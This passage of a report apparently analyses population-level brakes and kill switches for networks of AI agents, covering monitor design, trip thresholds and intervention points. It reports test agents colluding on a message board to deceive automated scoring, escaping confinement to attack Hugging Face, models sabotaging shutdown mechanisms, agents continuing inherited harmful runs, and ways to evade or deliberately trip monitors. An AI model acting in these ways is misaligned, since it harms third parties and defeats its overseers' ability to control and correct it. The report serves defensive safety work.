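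This is a strong theoretical argument for a population-level brake. Cutting every agent's contacts by a third would stop the growth in this example without anyone having to find the infected agents. But d is the contact rate multiplied by the duration of the infection. If agents recover by correcting themselves, a brake that slows all their activity equally also delays recovery, so d stays the same. The brake would have to slow messages between agents more than it slows their corrections, or hold the agents back until people can isolate the infected ones.

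Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents adopt unsafe plans. They built 20 scenarios, in areas such as finance and medical privacy, in which an agent could carry out a prohibited action. Each model faced three versions of every scenario: a legitimate task, a direct request for the prohibited action, and an unfinished run in which a previous agent was about to take that action. In the third version, the only new instruction was to continue.

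| Model | Harm on legitimate tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after an inherited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Ordinary safety tests would not have revealed this weakness, because they rarely start a model partway through another agent's misconduct. The effect depended heavily on how far the previous agent had got. When Wu and colleagues cut the inherited record to a quarter, half or three-quarters of its length, DeepSeek never completed the harmful action, although it often stalled instead of acting safely.

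Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%. The results are therefore far too imprecise to estimate how often a first case arises. A model altered to refuse less wrote the unsafe records, so records that arise naturally might be less persuasive.

The larger gap is that Wu and colleagues tested only one handoff, from a prepared record to one recipient. They acknowledge that the model's predictions for whole networks remain untested, and nobody has measured R₀ for a real population of agents. They did show that unintended contact is possible. In one widely available set-up for testing coding agents, two runs that were supposed to be separate could, by default, exchange information over a shared network.

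### Predicting a population from one agent

Designers of a brake would like to know before deployment how easily a population tips into collective behaviour. Baumann and Starnini (2026) show in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that this can be predicted in a simple case. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of those accounts shared the post.

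Baumann and Starnini first questioned single agents, 200 times for each combination of sharing contacts (m) and total contacts (k). This gave f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares in one decision. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if the agent had a 10% chance of sharing after one contact shared, 20% after a second and 30% after a third, the probability that it would have shared by the third would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

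These probabilities and the structure of the network together predicted how far posts spread in the full simulation. They also predicted the tipping point, which is the fraction of agents that must initially share a post for it to reach at least half the population. In a random network where agents had five contacts on average, the tipping point ranged from about 6% to 21%, depending only on which of four posts the agents saw.

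Simpler measurements, such as the fraction of an agent's contacts sharing a post, failed to predict whether the agent would share it. An agent with 2 of 10 contacts sharing almost never shared, but one with 20 of 100 did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, even though the fraction was the same.

This accuracy is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so the measurement covered everything that could influence them. Deployed agents have memories, different instructions and much more information. Measuring even this simple case took about two million queries per post. Small measurement errors also matter most near the tipping point, where a brake would need the prediction to be reliable.

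### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in its internal systems. The intruder had gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the intrusion.

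Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. They then needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial language models refused the task because the log looked like an attack, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

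When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible but did not know who was running it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* confirms that the company had contained the attack by then.

OpenAI didn't yet know either. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison, the two companies then realised they were looking at the same incident. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after the disclosure and about a week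 after the attack peaked.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had confined them to environments without general internet access, but some got out and launched the main attack from a server that belonged to neither company (Fortune, 2026). Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisation Redwood Research, summarises an independent investigation with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It found that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined the attack. Not all 1,200 necessarily left their environments.

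The agents joined gradually, which resembles contagion. Forlini reports that they exchanged about 70,000 messages, and that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could deceive it. But they had the same kinds of task and the same incentive. Some tasks may have been impossible, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the hardest 22%. So many agents could have reached the same idea independently, as in the trading scenarios. The published counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

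Hugging Face's response shows that a defender can contain an attack by AI agents without knowing who owns them. The response was not a population-level brake, because staff had to identify the intrusion and then cut off only that access. It also protected only Hugging Face, although the agents had breached several other services.

OpenAI was in a better position to stop the whole population because it ran all the agents. A sudden rise in messages between supposedly separate agents might have been a signal. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner, but nobody has tested how often a brake based on those signs would have tripped falsely.

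### Which failures a brake can help with

The table sorts the failures by how fast the damage grows and whether people can reverse it, which together decide how much a brake can help. Placing each failure required judgement because the experiments counted rounds or decisions, not minutes.

| | Mostly reversible | Mostly irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Fast (seconds to minutes) | Overload of a shared service | Wrong payments or deletions by many agents at once |
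| Slow (hours to days) | Herding towards one supplier or product | Theft of private data, as in the Hugging Face attack |

An automatic brake works best against overload, because requests can wait, which gives the service time to recover. It is less clear how well a brake suits trading on a false report. Prices can rebound within minutes, as they did in the Flash Crash, but traders who sold at the bottom keep their losses unless the exchange cancels the trades.

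A brake can stop further payments and deletions, but it can't undo those already made. It would therefore need a sensitive threshold, even though this would cause more false trips. A delay before such actions take effect might work better, because it would make some of them reversible.

Slow failures leave time to find the cause and apply a narrower remedy, but only if somebody notices them. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had days to act but didn't know that its agents were involved, so an alarm that reached a person could have helped as much as an automatic stop. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

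An unsafe plan could spread between agents slowly or quickly. With an R₀ of 1.2, each generation of infected sessions is 20% larger than the one before, so the fortieth is about 1,500 times the size of the original. If agents take a minute to pass on the plan, reaching that size takes 40 minutes, and only an automatic brake could act in time. If they take a day, people have almost six weeks to respond.

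## What to measure and when to trip

Agent ecosystems have no known equivalent of grid frequency, a single number that anyone on the network can read and that moves further from normal as the danger grows. A stock index is a poorer signal than grid frequency because it can fall for good reasons, but at least everyone can see it.

How much anyone can observe depends on where the agents interact. The operator of a marketplace can monitor every agent that trades there, but the open internet has no such operator. According to Reid and colleagues, methods for reconstructing overall agent activity from volunteers' data are at an early stage.

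### Candidate signals

Many services already monitor their own traffic and errors. Using such measurements to brake a whole population of agents is still only a proposal.

| Signal | Who could see it | What it would miss | Harmless event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or transactions per second | Each service, for its own traffic | Harm that takes few actions, such as data theft | A popular concert going on sale |
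| Similarity of actions | A marketplace or model provider with many owners' agents | A population that always asks for too much | Agents all correcting a wrong price |
| Draw on a shared resource | The resource's operator | Damage spread thinly over many resources | A seasonal peak |
| Error and retry rates | The service and the agents' owners | Wrong actions that succeed, such as mistaken payments | An expired password after routine maintenance |
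| New agents or tools | Registries, hosting companies and model providers | Existing agents that change their behaviour | The launch of a popular agent product |

Request counts are the easiest to collect, but a service often can't tell which requests come from agents. An agent can use a website built for people without identifying itself, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests meant to keep software out. Some payment systems do identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the buyer's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase.

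*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, suggests that a payments monitor could track agents' share of all transactions, their concentration in particular market segments or periods, correlations between their actions, and early signs that they are causing stress. The share can mislead because it rises when people make fewer payments, even if agents make no more. A count of agents' payments avoids this problem. If agents make 50 payments a minute around the clock, while people make 950 a minute by day and 200 at night, the agents' share rises from 5% to 20% every night.

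Reid and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by tracking how many agents switch sellers at once and how closely their actions correlate. A marketplace can do this for its own users. A model provider handles requests from many owners, but it may not see what the agents do with the answers, and it can't see agents that run on a rival's models.

The draw on a shared resource comes closest to grid frequency, because it shows directly how much capacity is left. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a fixed pool of credits for an online service, which refills every day. Each agent has a reason to spend credits but not to save them, so the pool runs out early and every agent's work stalls. A brake could compare spending with the time left. If the agents have used 60% of the pool after six hours, at that rate they will empty it after ten. The weakness is that the operator needs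 to know the safe limit and measure each resource separately.

Errors and retries tend to be late warning signs, since a service usually starts refusing requests only when it is already in trouble. They can also understate the problem. In the experiment with rate-limit messages, most agents that received a vague refusal gave up, so the retry count would have stayed low while their users' work failed.

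The growth in new agents and tools is hard to use as a trigger because rapid growth is normal. Reid and colleagues cite research by Britain's AI Security Institute on tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The share of these tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. If the threshold had been based on the early figure, ordinary progress would have tripped the brake. *How are AI agents used?* also acknowledges that public collections of tools show only part of what agents can do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a narrower measure, the rate at which an existing agent creates new ones, which is less likely to rise just because the technology is popular.

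Requiring two signals to agree reduces false trips but misses more real dangers. If each signal gives a false trip in 1% of hours, independently of the other, both do so in 0.01% of hours. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because a product launch raises both the request count and the draw on servers. If each signal catches 90% of real dangers, also independently, the pair catches 81%.

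### How correlation moves the threshold

Even a perfectly measured signal varies on ordinary days, and correlated behaviour makes it vary far more. Suppose 10,000 agents use a service, and each has a 0.1 probability of making a request in any minute. The average is 1,000 requests a minute. If the agents act independently, the standard deviation is 30, so a threshold of 1,150 is five standard deviations above the average. Ordinary activity crosses it about once every two million minutes, or four years.

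Now suppose the correlation between any two agents' decisions is 0.01. In the formula Mori and Johnson use, this multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101. The standard deviation rises to about 301, so the threshold is only half a standard deviation above the average, and ordinary activity crosses it in roughly 31% of minutes.

| Correlation between two agents | Standard deviation | Minutes above 1,150 | Threshold five standard deviations above average |
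|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | about 1 in 2 million | 1,150 |
| 0.0001 | 42 | about 1 in 5,000 | 1,212 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 6.6% | 1,497 |
| 0.01 | 301 | 31% | 2,507 |

The rows with correlation assume that the total follows a bell curve. At a correlation of 0.01, the designer would have to raise the threshold to about 2,500 to avoid constant false trips. The brake would then fail to trip during a dangerous doubling of traffic from 1,000 to 2,000.

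A correlation of 0.01 is very hard to detect by looking at individual agents. If one agent makes a request, the probability that a particular other agent does so rises from 10% to 10.9%. With a million independent agents, the standard deviation of the number making requests would be only 0.3% of the average, but with this correlation it stays at about 30% however many agents there are.

The operator can estimate the correlation without data on individual agents by comparing the variance of past totals with the variance that independent agents would produce. A ratio of 101 here would mean a correlation of 0.01. This method needs a good estimate of the number of agents, which fake identities would distort. The ratio also rises because most people give their agents work at similar hours. A correlation measured in quiet weeks may underestimate the correlation in a crisis, when agents react to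 the same alarming news.

Two populations with the same correlation can need different thresholds. Suppose the 10,000 agents act independently nearly all the time, but about once in 900 minutes they all make a request together. The correlation between any two agents is again 0.01. But the total almost never passes 1,150 in the other minutes, so nearly every crossing is a real surge of 10,000 requests, and a threshold of 1,150 would suit this population well. The designer therefore has to look at the full record of past totals, not only their variance.

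### Rates of change, levels and the cost of false trips

A brake can also trip on how fast the signal rises. In the example with a correlation of 0.01, suppose the agents are correlated because they follow the working day. Neighbouring minutes then have almost the same background level, so the change from one minute to the next has a standard deviation of about 42, and a rise of 210 in a minute would be a clear warning. If the agents are instead correlated because they respond to fresh news every minute, the standard deviation of the change is about 426, and a trigger set at 210 would produce false trips all day.

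Like the price bands for single shares, rate-of-change triggers miss slow movements. Traffic that rises by 5% a minute never exceeds a limit of 10% a minute, but it doubles in about 14 minutes. A brake therefore needs a fixed threshold as well.

With several thresholds, the first response can be mild. If readings are taken every minute and are independent, ordinary activity in the same correlated population would cross 1,500 about 70 times a day, 2,000 once every day and a half, and 2,500 once in six years. Nobody would keep reading 70 alerts a day, so the response at 1,500 would have to be an automatic slowdown that few users notice. Crossings of 2,500 would probably happen more often than once in six years, because extremes tend to be more common in real traffic than in a bell curve.

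The right threshold also depends on what a trip costs. Suppose a trip costs C whether or not the danger is real, and avoids a loss of L if it is. Tripping is worthwhile when

probability of real danger > C / L

If a slowdown costs users $1 million and can avoid a loss of $50 million, it is worth triggering whenever the probability of danger exceeds 2%. Suppose real danger arises in one minute out of 10,000, and the brake trips in every dangerous minute and in one safe minute out of 1,000. Only about 9% of trips then occur during real danger, but that is enough to justify a slowdown. A complete halt that avoids the same loss but costs $20 million requires a probability above 40%, so this signal would not justify one.

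This calculation requires an estimate of how often real danger arises, which nobody has for AI agents. It also leaves out how users react to false trips. After ten in a row, they may find ways around the brake, even if the eleventh trip would have prevented more harm than the first ten caused.

### Hidden or published triggers

US stock exchanges publish their exact thresholds. For brakes that protect a shared resource, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds hidden so that participants' agents can't game the trigger. Tomašev and colleagues also want hidden triggers, which they compare to financial audits. They cite Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it, and would withhold details of the monitoring systems from every agent in the market.

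How much harm gaming does depends on what the threshold measures. If a database can safely answer 50,000 requests a minute, agents that keep the total at 49,000 are doing what the designer wants, so keeping the threshold secret adds little. But a high rate of transactions between agents is only a sign of possible trouble. Agents could lower the rate without reducing the danger by combining ten small transactions into one large one, or by moving to a service that isn't counted. Secrecy makes more sense for indirect measures like this.

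Publishing the threshold lets businesses that rely on agents plan for a halt. It also lets outsiders check whether the brake tripped when it should have, as they did after the US trading halts of March 2020. A secret threshold gives an unfair advantage to anyone who learns it, such as a former employee of the operator. Apart from gaming, the main drawback of publication is that it can create a magnet effect.

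A fixed threshold may not stay secret, because an owner with enough agents to move the total can find it by experiment. If the threshold lies between 1,000 and 2,000 requests, testing the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time, so seven tests narrow it to within eight requests. About half of those tests would trip the brake, which might expose the owner, but a patient owner could also learn from trips that others cause. This is a good reason to use the changing triggers that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

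A designer could combine the two approaches by publishing the signal and a range, such as 1,400 to 1,600 requests, and picking a random threshold from that range each day. Businesses would know that the brake never trips below 1,400 requests, but agents would not know the exact threshold to stay under. The operator could publish each day's threshold afterwards so that outsiders could check it.

### Tripping the brake on purpose

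Someone may want to trip the brake deliberately. A seller could do it to disrupt a competitor whose customers buy through agents, and a trader could bet on the disruption beforehand. Because the brake acts without identifying a culprit, whoever tripped it might escape notice.

With 10,000 independent agents and a threshold of 1,150, an attacker needs about 150 extra requests to trip the brake in an average minute. At the higher threshold of 2,500, the attacker needs about 1,500. But correlated traffic already exceeds 1,500 requests in about 5% of minutes, and an attacker who waits for one of those needs at most 1,000 more. Hiding the threshold helps little, since the attacker can keep adding requests until the brake trips. Fake identities make the extra requests look as if they come from many owners, and Reid and colleagues warn that such identities can distort any process that treats the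 number of agents as a signal.

One defence is to limit how much each verified owner can add to the signal. If the brake counts at most 20 requests from any owner, an attacker needs 75 verified owners to add 1,500. This could work for a signal that measures how widespread a behaviour is, but it would be dangerous for one that measures load, because a server has to handle every request, whoever sent it.

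Charging for each action is another option. Tomašev and colleagues propose tiny taxes on interactions between agents to discourage spam, but acknowledge that these have risks and downsides. At one cent per request, 1,500 extra requests would cost $15, which would not deter anyone who stood to gain from halting a market. They also warn that whoever captures the central infrastructure could use the safety mechanisms as weapons, in which case the attacker would not need fake traffic.

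### How fast monitors have to work

A well-chosen signal is useless if the brake reads it too slowly. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate how quickly the brake must read it. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

Their fourth chapter models an agent whose risk starts to drift towards a limit after something goes wrong, such as an attacker planting instructions in a document it reads. Monitors take noisy readings at fixed intervals, and a controller intervenes once the evidence is strong enough. The model describes one agent, but the same reasoning applies to a population's total activity if the danger is a safety margin that shrinks over time.

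The average time to detect the problem is

Δ × (1/2 + ln(1/α) / D)

Here Δ is the time between readings, α is the accepted false-alarm level, and D is the amount of evidence each reading adds. Detection and the controller's reaction must together take less time than the drift takes to use up the margin. Nagaraj and Lee call this the Nyquist condition, after the rule for how often a recorder must sample a signal to capture it.

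In the trading example, a risk engine reads an agent's borrowing every 0.1 seconds, α is 0.001 and D is 0.2. Detection takes about 3.5 seconds and reaction takes 0.05 seconds. The margin is 2 units and the drift is 0.1 units per second, so the agent would reach its limit after 20 seconds, and the controller acts with more than four-fifths of the margin left. With a reading only every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes. The longest interval that satisfies the condition is about 0.57 seconds, which leaves no spare time if detection is slower than expected.

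Under the formula, reducing false trips also lengthens the delay. In this example, each tenfold reduction in α adds 1.15 seconds. The monitors will often miss a problem that starts and ends within a second or two, because they need several seconds of evidence.

Nagaraj and Lee recommend monitoring what agents attempt as well as what the controls let through. If a rate limit caps accepted requests at 1,000 a minute, the count of accepted requests is the same whether agents attempt 1,000 or 5,000. The better the control works, the less this count shows about the danger, which is still visible in the count of attempts.

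### Why more monitors may not help

Adding monitors helps only if their errors differ. As with averaging over different language models, averaging over monitors does not remove the error they share. If any two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging over ten monitors reduces the variance of the error by 63%, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than 70%. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of five monitors that all read one activity log, so falsifying that log misleads all five. Monitors with shared noise can still detect trouble, but adding more hardly speeds up detection.

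Some problems don't change anything the monitors measure. Suppose every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations but none records their targets. If the agent stops deleting files in a test area and starts deleting them in the main code at the same rate, the count stays the same. Adding more of these monitors or taking readings more often would not reveal the shift, but adding one that records targets could.

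Nagaraj and Lee recommend that monitors take turns, with a random shift inside each turn. Suppose ten monitors each take a reading every 30 seconds. If they all do so together, an agent goes unobserved for 30 seconds between readings. If they take turns at fixed times, the gap is three seconds, but an agent that learns the schedule can act within it. With the random shift, the gap never exceeds six seconds, and an agent can't predict exactly when the next reading will come. On average, evidence accumulates equally fast under all three schedules.

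Monitors may also be compromised. One false report can move an average by any amount, whereas a median stays reliable as long as fewer than half of the monitors are compromised. The median of honest reports is less precise than their average, so detection takes about 57% longer. Using the median works only when the monitors measure the same thing. If five companies each report their own agents' traffic, the brake needs the sum, and a median can't replace it.

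Nagaraj and Lee checked their formulas by simulation. The predicted detection delay was off by about 14%, but the other results matched closely. The simulations use only illustrative parameters, and they test the mathematics, not how well it describes deployed agents. Nobody has yet measured how fast real agent failures grow or how strongly real monitors' errors correlate. Nagaraj and Lee call calibrating the parameters to real systems the central open problem.

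### Irreversible events

Their most pessimistic result concerns events that nobody can undo, such as a completed payment or the deletion of a production database. In the model, such events arrive at random at an average rate Λ. The probability of at least one during a period T is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of one per 1,000 days, this probability is about 31% over a year. It is the same under every runtime policy, meaning any rule that observes running agents and intervenes, even with more monitors, a lower threshold or faster readings. Only measures taken beforehand, such as removing an agent's permission to make payments, reduce Λ.

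The result depends on Nagaraj and Lee's stated assumption that the irreversible act takes no time and that its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, not on anything the controller does while the agent runs. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this. Their simulation can't test the assumption, because it draws the time of the event independently of the controls.

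They defend the assumption by arguing that the controller learns of the event only when it happens, which is too late. This is convincing for a single event without warning, but less so for a population. A halted agent can't send payments, so a brake that trips on an earlier sign lowers the rate of later payments. The formula also gives the probability of at least one event, while the damage often depends on how many there are. Suppose a shared fault makes 10,000 agents send one wrong payment each, at a combined rate of 50 per second. A brake that waits for the first wrong payment can't prevent that one, but if it acts after 3.55 seconds, as in the trading example, about 180 wrong payments go out instead of 10,000.

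A standing rate limit, which slows every action from the start, is harder to classify. Nagaraj and Lee treat rate limiting as a runtime control when a suspected problem triggers it, but they treat a mandatory settlement delay or confirmation step as prevention because the designer builds it in before the agents run. By that reasoning, their result does not cover a standing limit that reduces the number of irreversible actions or delays each one long enough for somebody to cancel it.

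Suppose a population of agents sends 10,000 payments a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The probability of at least one catastrophe in 30 days is about 26%. A standing cap of 1,000 payments a day reduces it to 3%, even if nobody monitors the agents. But this works only if the other 9,000 payments never go out, or go out after an effective check. If the cap only delays them, the agents take the same risks more slowly. A cap of 20,000 a day would have no effect on an ordinary day, when the agents send only 10,000.

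A queue can help in another way if payments in it can still be cancelled, because the assumption that the irreversible act takes zero time then no longer holds. Nagaraj and Lee expect the event to become easier to control as the delay grows beyond the time needed to detect and react. In the trading example, holding each payment for ten seconds would usually give the brake time to cancel it. A rate limit that refuses excess payments and completes the rest at once gives the brake no time to cancel the ones it lets through.

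## What the brake slows or stops, and where

One of the mildest things a brake can do is hold each payment for ten seconds so that somebody can cancel it. Harsher actions prevent more harm but also interrupt more legitimate work. Each action is available only to whoever controls the relevant part of the technical chain between an agent and the outside world.

### From a short delay to a full pause

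| Action | Effect on an agent | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Its actions take effect after a wait | Anything that nobody cancels during the wait |
| Higher fees | Each action costs its owner more | Agents whose owners can afford the fee |
| Lower rate limit | It completes fewer actions per minute | Harm that takes few actions |
| No new sessions | It finishes its current task but can't start another | Agents that are already running |
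| Read-only access | It can look things up but change nothing | Theft of private data |
| Full pause | It does nothing | The effects of what it has already done |

The order is approximate, because read-only access hardly affects an agent that does research but has the same effect as a full pause on one that pays invoices. A brake can also combine several actions in tiers. The DeepMind sketch, for example, starts with fees and rate limits and ends with a full pause. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes a US bill with a similar scale. If an AI system threatened to cause a catastrophe, its developer would have to slow it, suspend it or switch it off.

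A fee lets each owner decide which actions are still worth paying for, so the actions that owners value least stop first. But a bank can outbid a charity whose work matters more, and an agent with no spending limit may pay the fee and continue.

Refusing new sessions lets every running task finish, so it does little damage, but it works slowly. If sessions end at random and last ten minutes on average, activity falls by 20% in about 2.2 minutes. If they last eight hours on average, the same reduction takes about 107 minutes. This action will become less useful as agents take on longer tasks.

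### Six places to halt an agent

A language model can send an email only by producing a request, which the program that holds the email account carries out. Because of this division, *The Law of Stop* distinguishes six places where somebody could halt an agent. The table adds the actions that suit each one.

| Site | Usual controller | Suitable actions | What a halt there leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
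| The model's output | Model provider | Higher fees, lower rate limits, no new sessions | Instructions already issued may still take effect |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent's owner | Delay, lower rate limits, read-only access | The program may retry or use another tool |
| The server running the agent's program | The owner or a cloud company | No new sessions, full pause | The program can start again elsewhere |
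| The servers running the model | Model provider | Full pause | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Full pause | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Full pause | Outside effects remain, and logs may be damaged |

The services that agents connect to can also apply a brake. A bank can delay payments and a marketplace can raise its fees, whichever model the agents use. Because each service also deals with agents from many owners, services are a natural place for a population-level brake.

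*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts interventions by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure to the software and communications that let AI systems act. Each level has an owner with technical control, who may not be the developer of the AI system. Each level offers narrow and broad actions. On the network, for example, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, an operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

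Feldgoise and colleagues want whoever orders a shutdown to trace the incident to its source and then choose the least disruptive measure that will halt it. The narrowest measures, such as blocking a single address, require knowing the source. A population-level brake skips the tracing, so it has to use broader measures. To keep them mild, its designers must settle beforehand who owns the intervention point, how to contact that owner, and how to check that the action worked.

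Braking at the hardware level is the bluntest choice. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches, limits on the connections between chips, and methods for classifying a data centre's work from outside. *The Law of Stop* cites other proposals that would make chips depend on a periodically renewed licence. Such controls might help to stop the training of a dangerous model, but as a brake on agents they would do too much damage, because the same processors may serve thousands of unrelated customers.

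### Why a halt at one point is partial

Suppose an agent is buying office chairs, and the model provider halts all output just after the model outputs an instruction to order 500. The program running the agent still places the order. If its owner has set up a backup, the program then switches to another company's model. If the furniture shop blocks the agent instead, the agent can buy from a competitor. If the owner shuts down the agent's server, a copy on another server may continue.

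These escape routes reduce the effect of a halt on the whole population. If one provider's models run 40% of the agents in a marketplace, and half of those can switch to another model automatically, halting that provider stops only 20% of the agents. The marketplace could stop all of them from trading there.

The best place for a brake therefore depends on the danger. An overloaded database can protect itself by refusing requests from every agent. If many agents share a fault in one model, its provider can reach them all, whereas a single service can reach only those that use it. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise expect different incidents to need different switches, and expect that an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broad ones together.

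The attack on Hugging Face revealed another possible site for a brake: the shared store of software components through which the OpenAI agents communicated. They should have been able to read the store but not change it. *The Law of Stop* notes that its six sites leave out such channels. Blocking the agents' changes to the store would have closed this channel while letting them continue their tests, though they might have found another.

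A brake can't rely on telling agents to stop. *The Law of Stop* reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that normally take priority over a user's. The experiment used contrived situations, so it is weak evidence of how often deployed agents would resist.

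Agents can also obey the wrong person. In another documented case, an agent shut itself down and deleted its files at the request of a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. If a brake consisted of a message to all agents, an attacker could forge it. Both problems are reasons to put the controls outside the model. Ordinary software can revoke an agent's password or close its connection whatever the model produces, provided the agent can't alter that software.

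### Brakes that operate today

Model providers limit how many requests each customer may send but, as with the booking service, such limits don't cap the total.

OpenAI has a more powerful control over its own research. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model runs, including agents in training and testing. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. That doesn't include the time needed to notice a problem, and OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents were involved in the Hugging Face attack. Even after a prompt decision, in the earlier example of a shared fault that sends 50 wrong payments per second, 1,750 would go out in 35 seconds.

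Control Room also stops model output when Control Room itself fails. For a research job, a needless stop wastes some computing time. If the same rule applied to agents that process a country's payments, a fault in the brake would cause an outage.

OpenAI says Control Room covers its research infrastructure, not its customers' agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from 18 November 2026, treats external deployment as a separate stage with its own protections against misuse and misalignment. Control Room acts on a decision about a job, not on an aggregate measure, so it is closer to a fast kill switch than to a population-level brake.

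A provider can also withdraw a model from everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to *The Law of Stop*, Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users and did not restore them worldwide until 1 July.

In October 2026, many website operators took the similarly blunt step of taking their sites offline after the maintainers of PHP, a widely used programming language, announced two critical flaws. According to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), nearly 70% of websites needed an update, and the flaws could give an attacker full control of a server. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, quotes a security company that was already seeing attack attempts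 using tools written with the help of AI.

Some operators closed their sites until they could repair them. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, carried out emergency maintenance and warned of disruptions. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) gives 12:30 am UTC on 22 October as the end of that work. Taking a site offline blocks both attackers and readers, so nobody has to tell them apart, but it protects only that site.

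Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, could act more broadly. Krebs on Security reports that Cloudflare introduced rules at 3:02 am UTC on 21 October to block requests that tried to exploit the flaws. One operator thus protected sites with many different owners within hours. But Cloudflare knew what the attack looked like, and its rules applied only to traffic that passed through its own network.

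None of these controls works across several operators, and people decided when to use most of them. They show that the technical means to slow or stop many agents exist, but a different party controls each one.

### How reach shrinks outside one organisation

Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

- Under singular governance, one organisation owns every agent. It can lower all their limits or pause them all, provided it knows where they are running.
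- Under federated governance, several organisations use a shared environment and accept its rules, as in a marketplace. The marketplace can restrict what the agents do there, but each organisation still controls its own agents.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. Each organisation can restrict its own agents and refuse to deal with others, but it can't stop them.

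Even in open environments, companies can cap their own agents' activity and decide in advance when the agents should stop dealing with outsiders, for example after unusual behaviour. This protects each company, but if many choose similar conditions for stopping, their agents may all withdraw at once, as traders did on the morning of 24 August 2015.

Self-hosted agents, which people run on their own computers, are the hardest for a brake to reach. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in January 2026, lets anyone create an agent that checks in to flights or deals with customer services on the open web. If the agent uses a commercial model, the model provider can still slow it. If the owner runs an open-weight model at home instead, no model provider is involved, and the brake can only act through the services the agent uses, the network it connects through or the electricity supply.

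Digital credentials could extend a brake's reach. If services accepted only agents with a valid credential, an issuer could cut agents off by not renewing their credentials. If credentials lasted ten minutes and agents renewed them at different times, half the agents would lose access within five minutes and the rest within ten.

This would work only for agents and services that had adopted the system, and no widely trusted issuer of credentials exists. Reid and colleagues add that frequent renewal works poorly for long-running agents. Without frequent renewal, an issuer in an open environment cannot reliably tell everyone who might check a credential that it is no longer valid.

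### A simulated brake on AI wealth managers

Nobody has tested a brake on a large population of deployed agents owned by many different people. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, offers the most detailed simulation of one so far. Each simulated client has an AI agent that manages investments, and every simulated day proceeds in four steps:

1. Each agent forms a view of future returns. Part of the view is common to all models, part belongs to one model provider and part to the individual client.
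2. If the client talks to the agent that day, which is more likely after a large market move, the agent updates its target portfolio.
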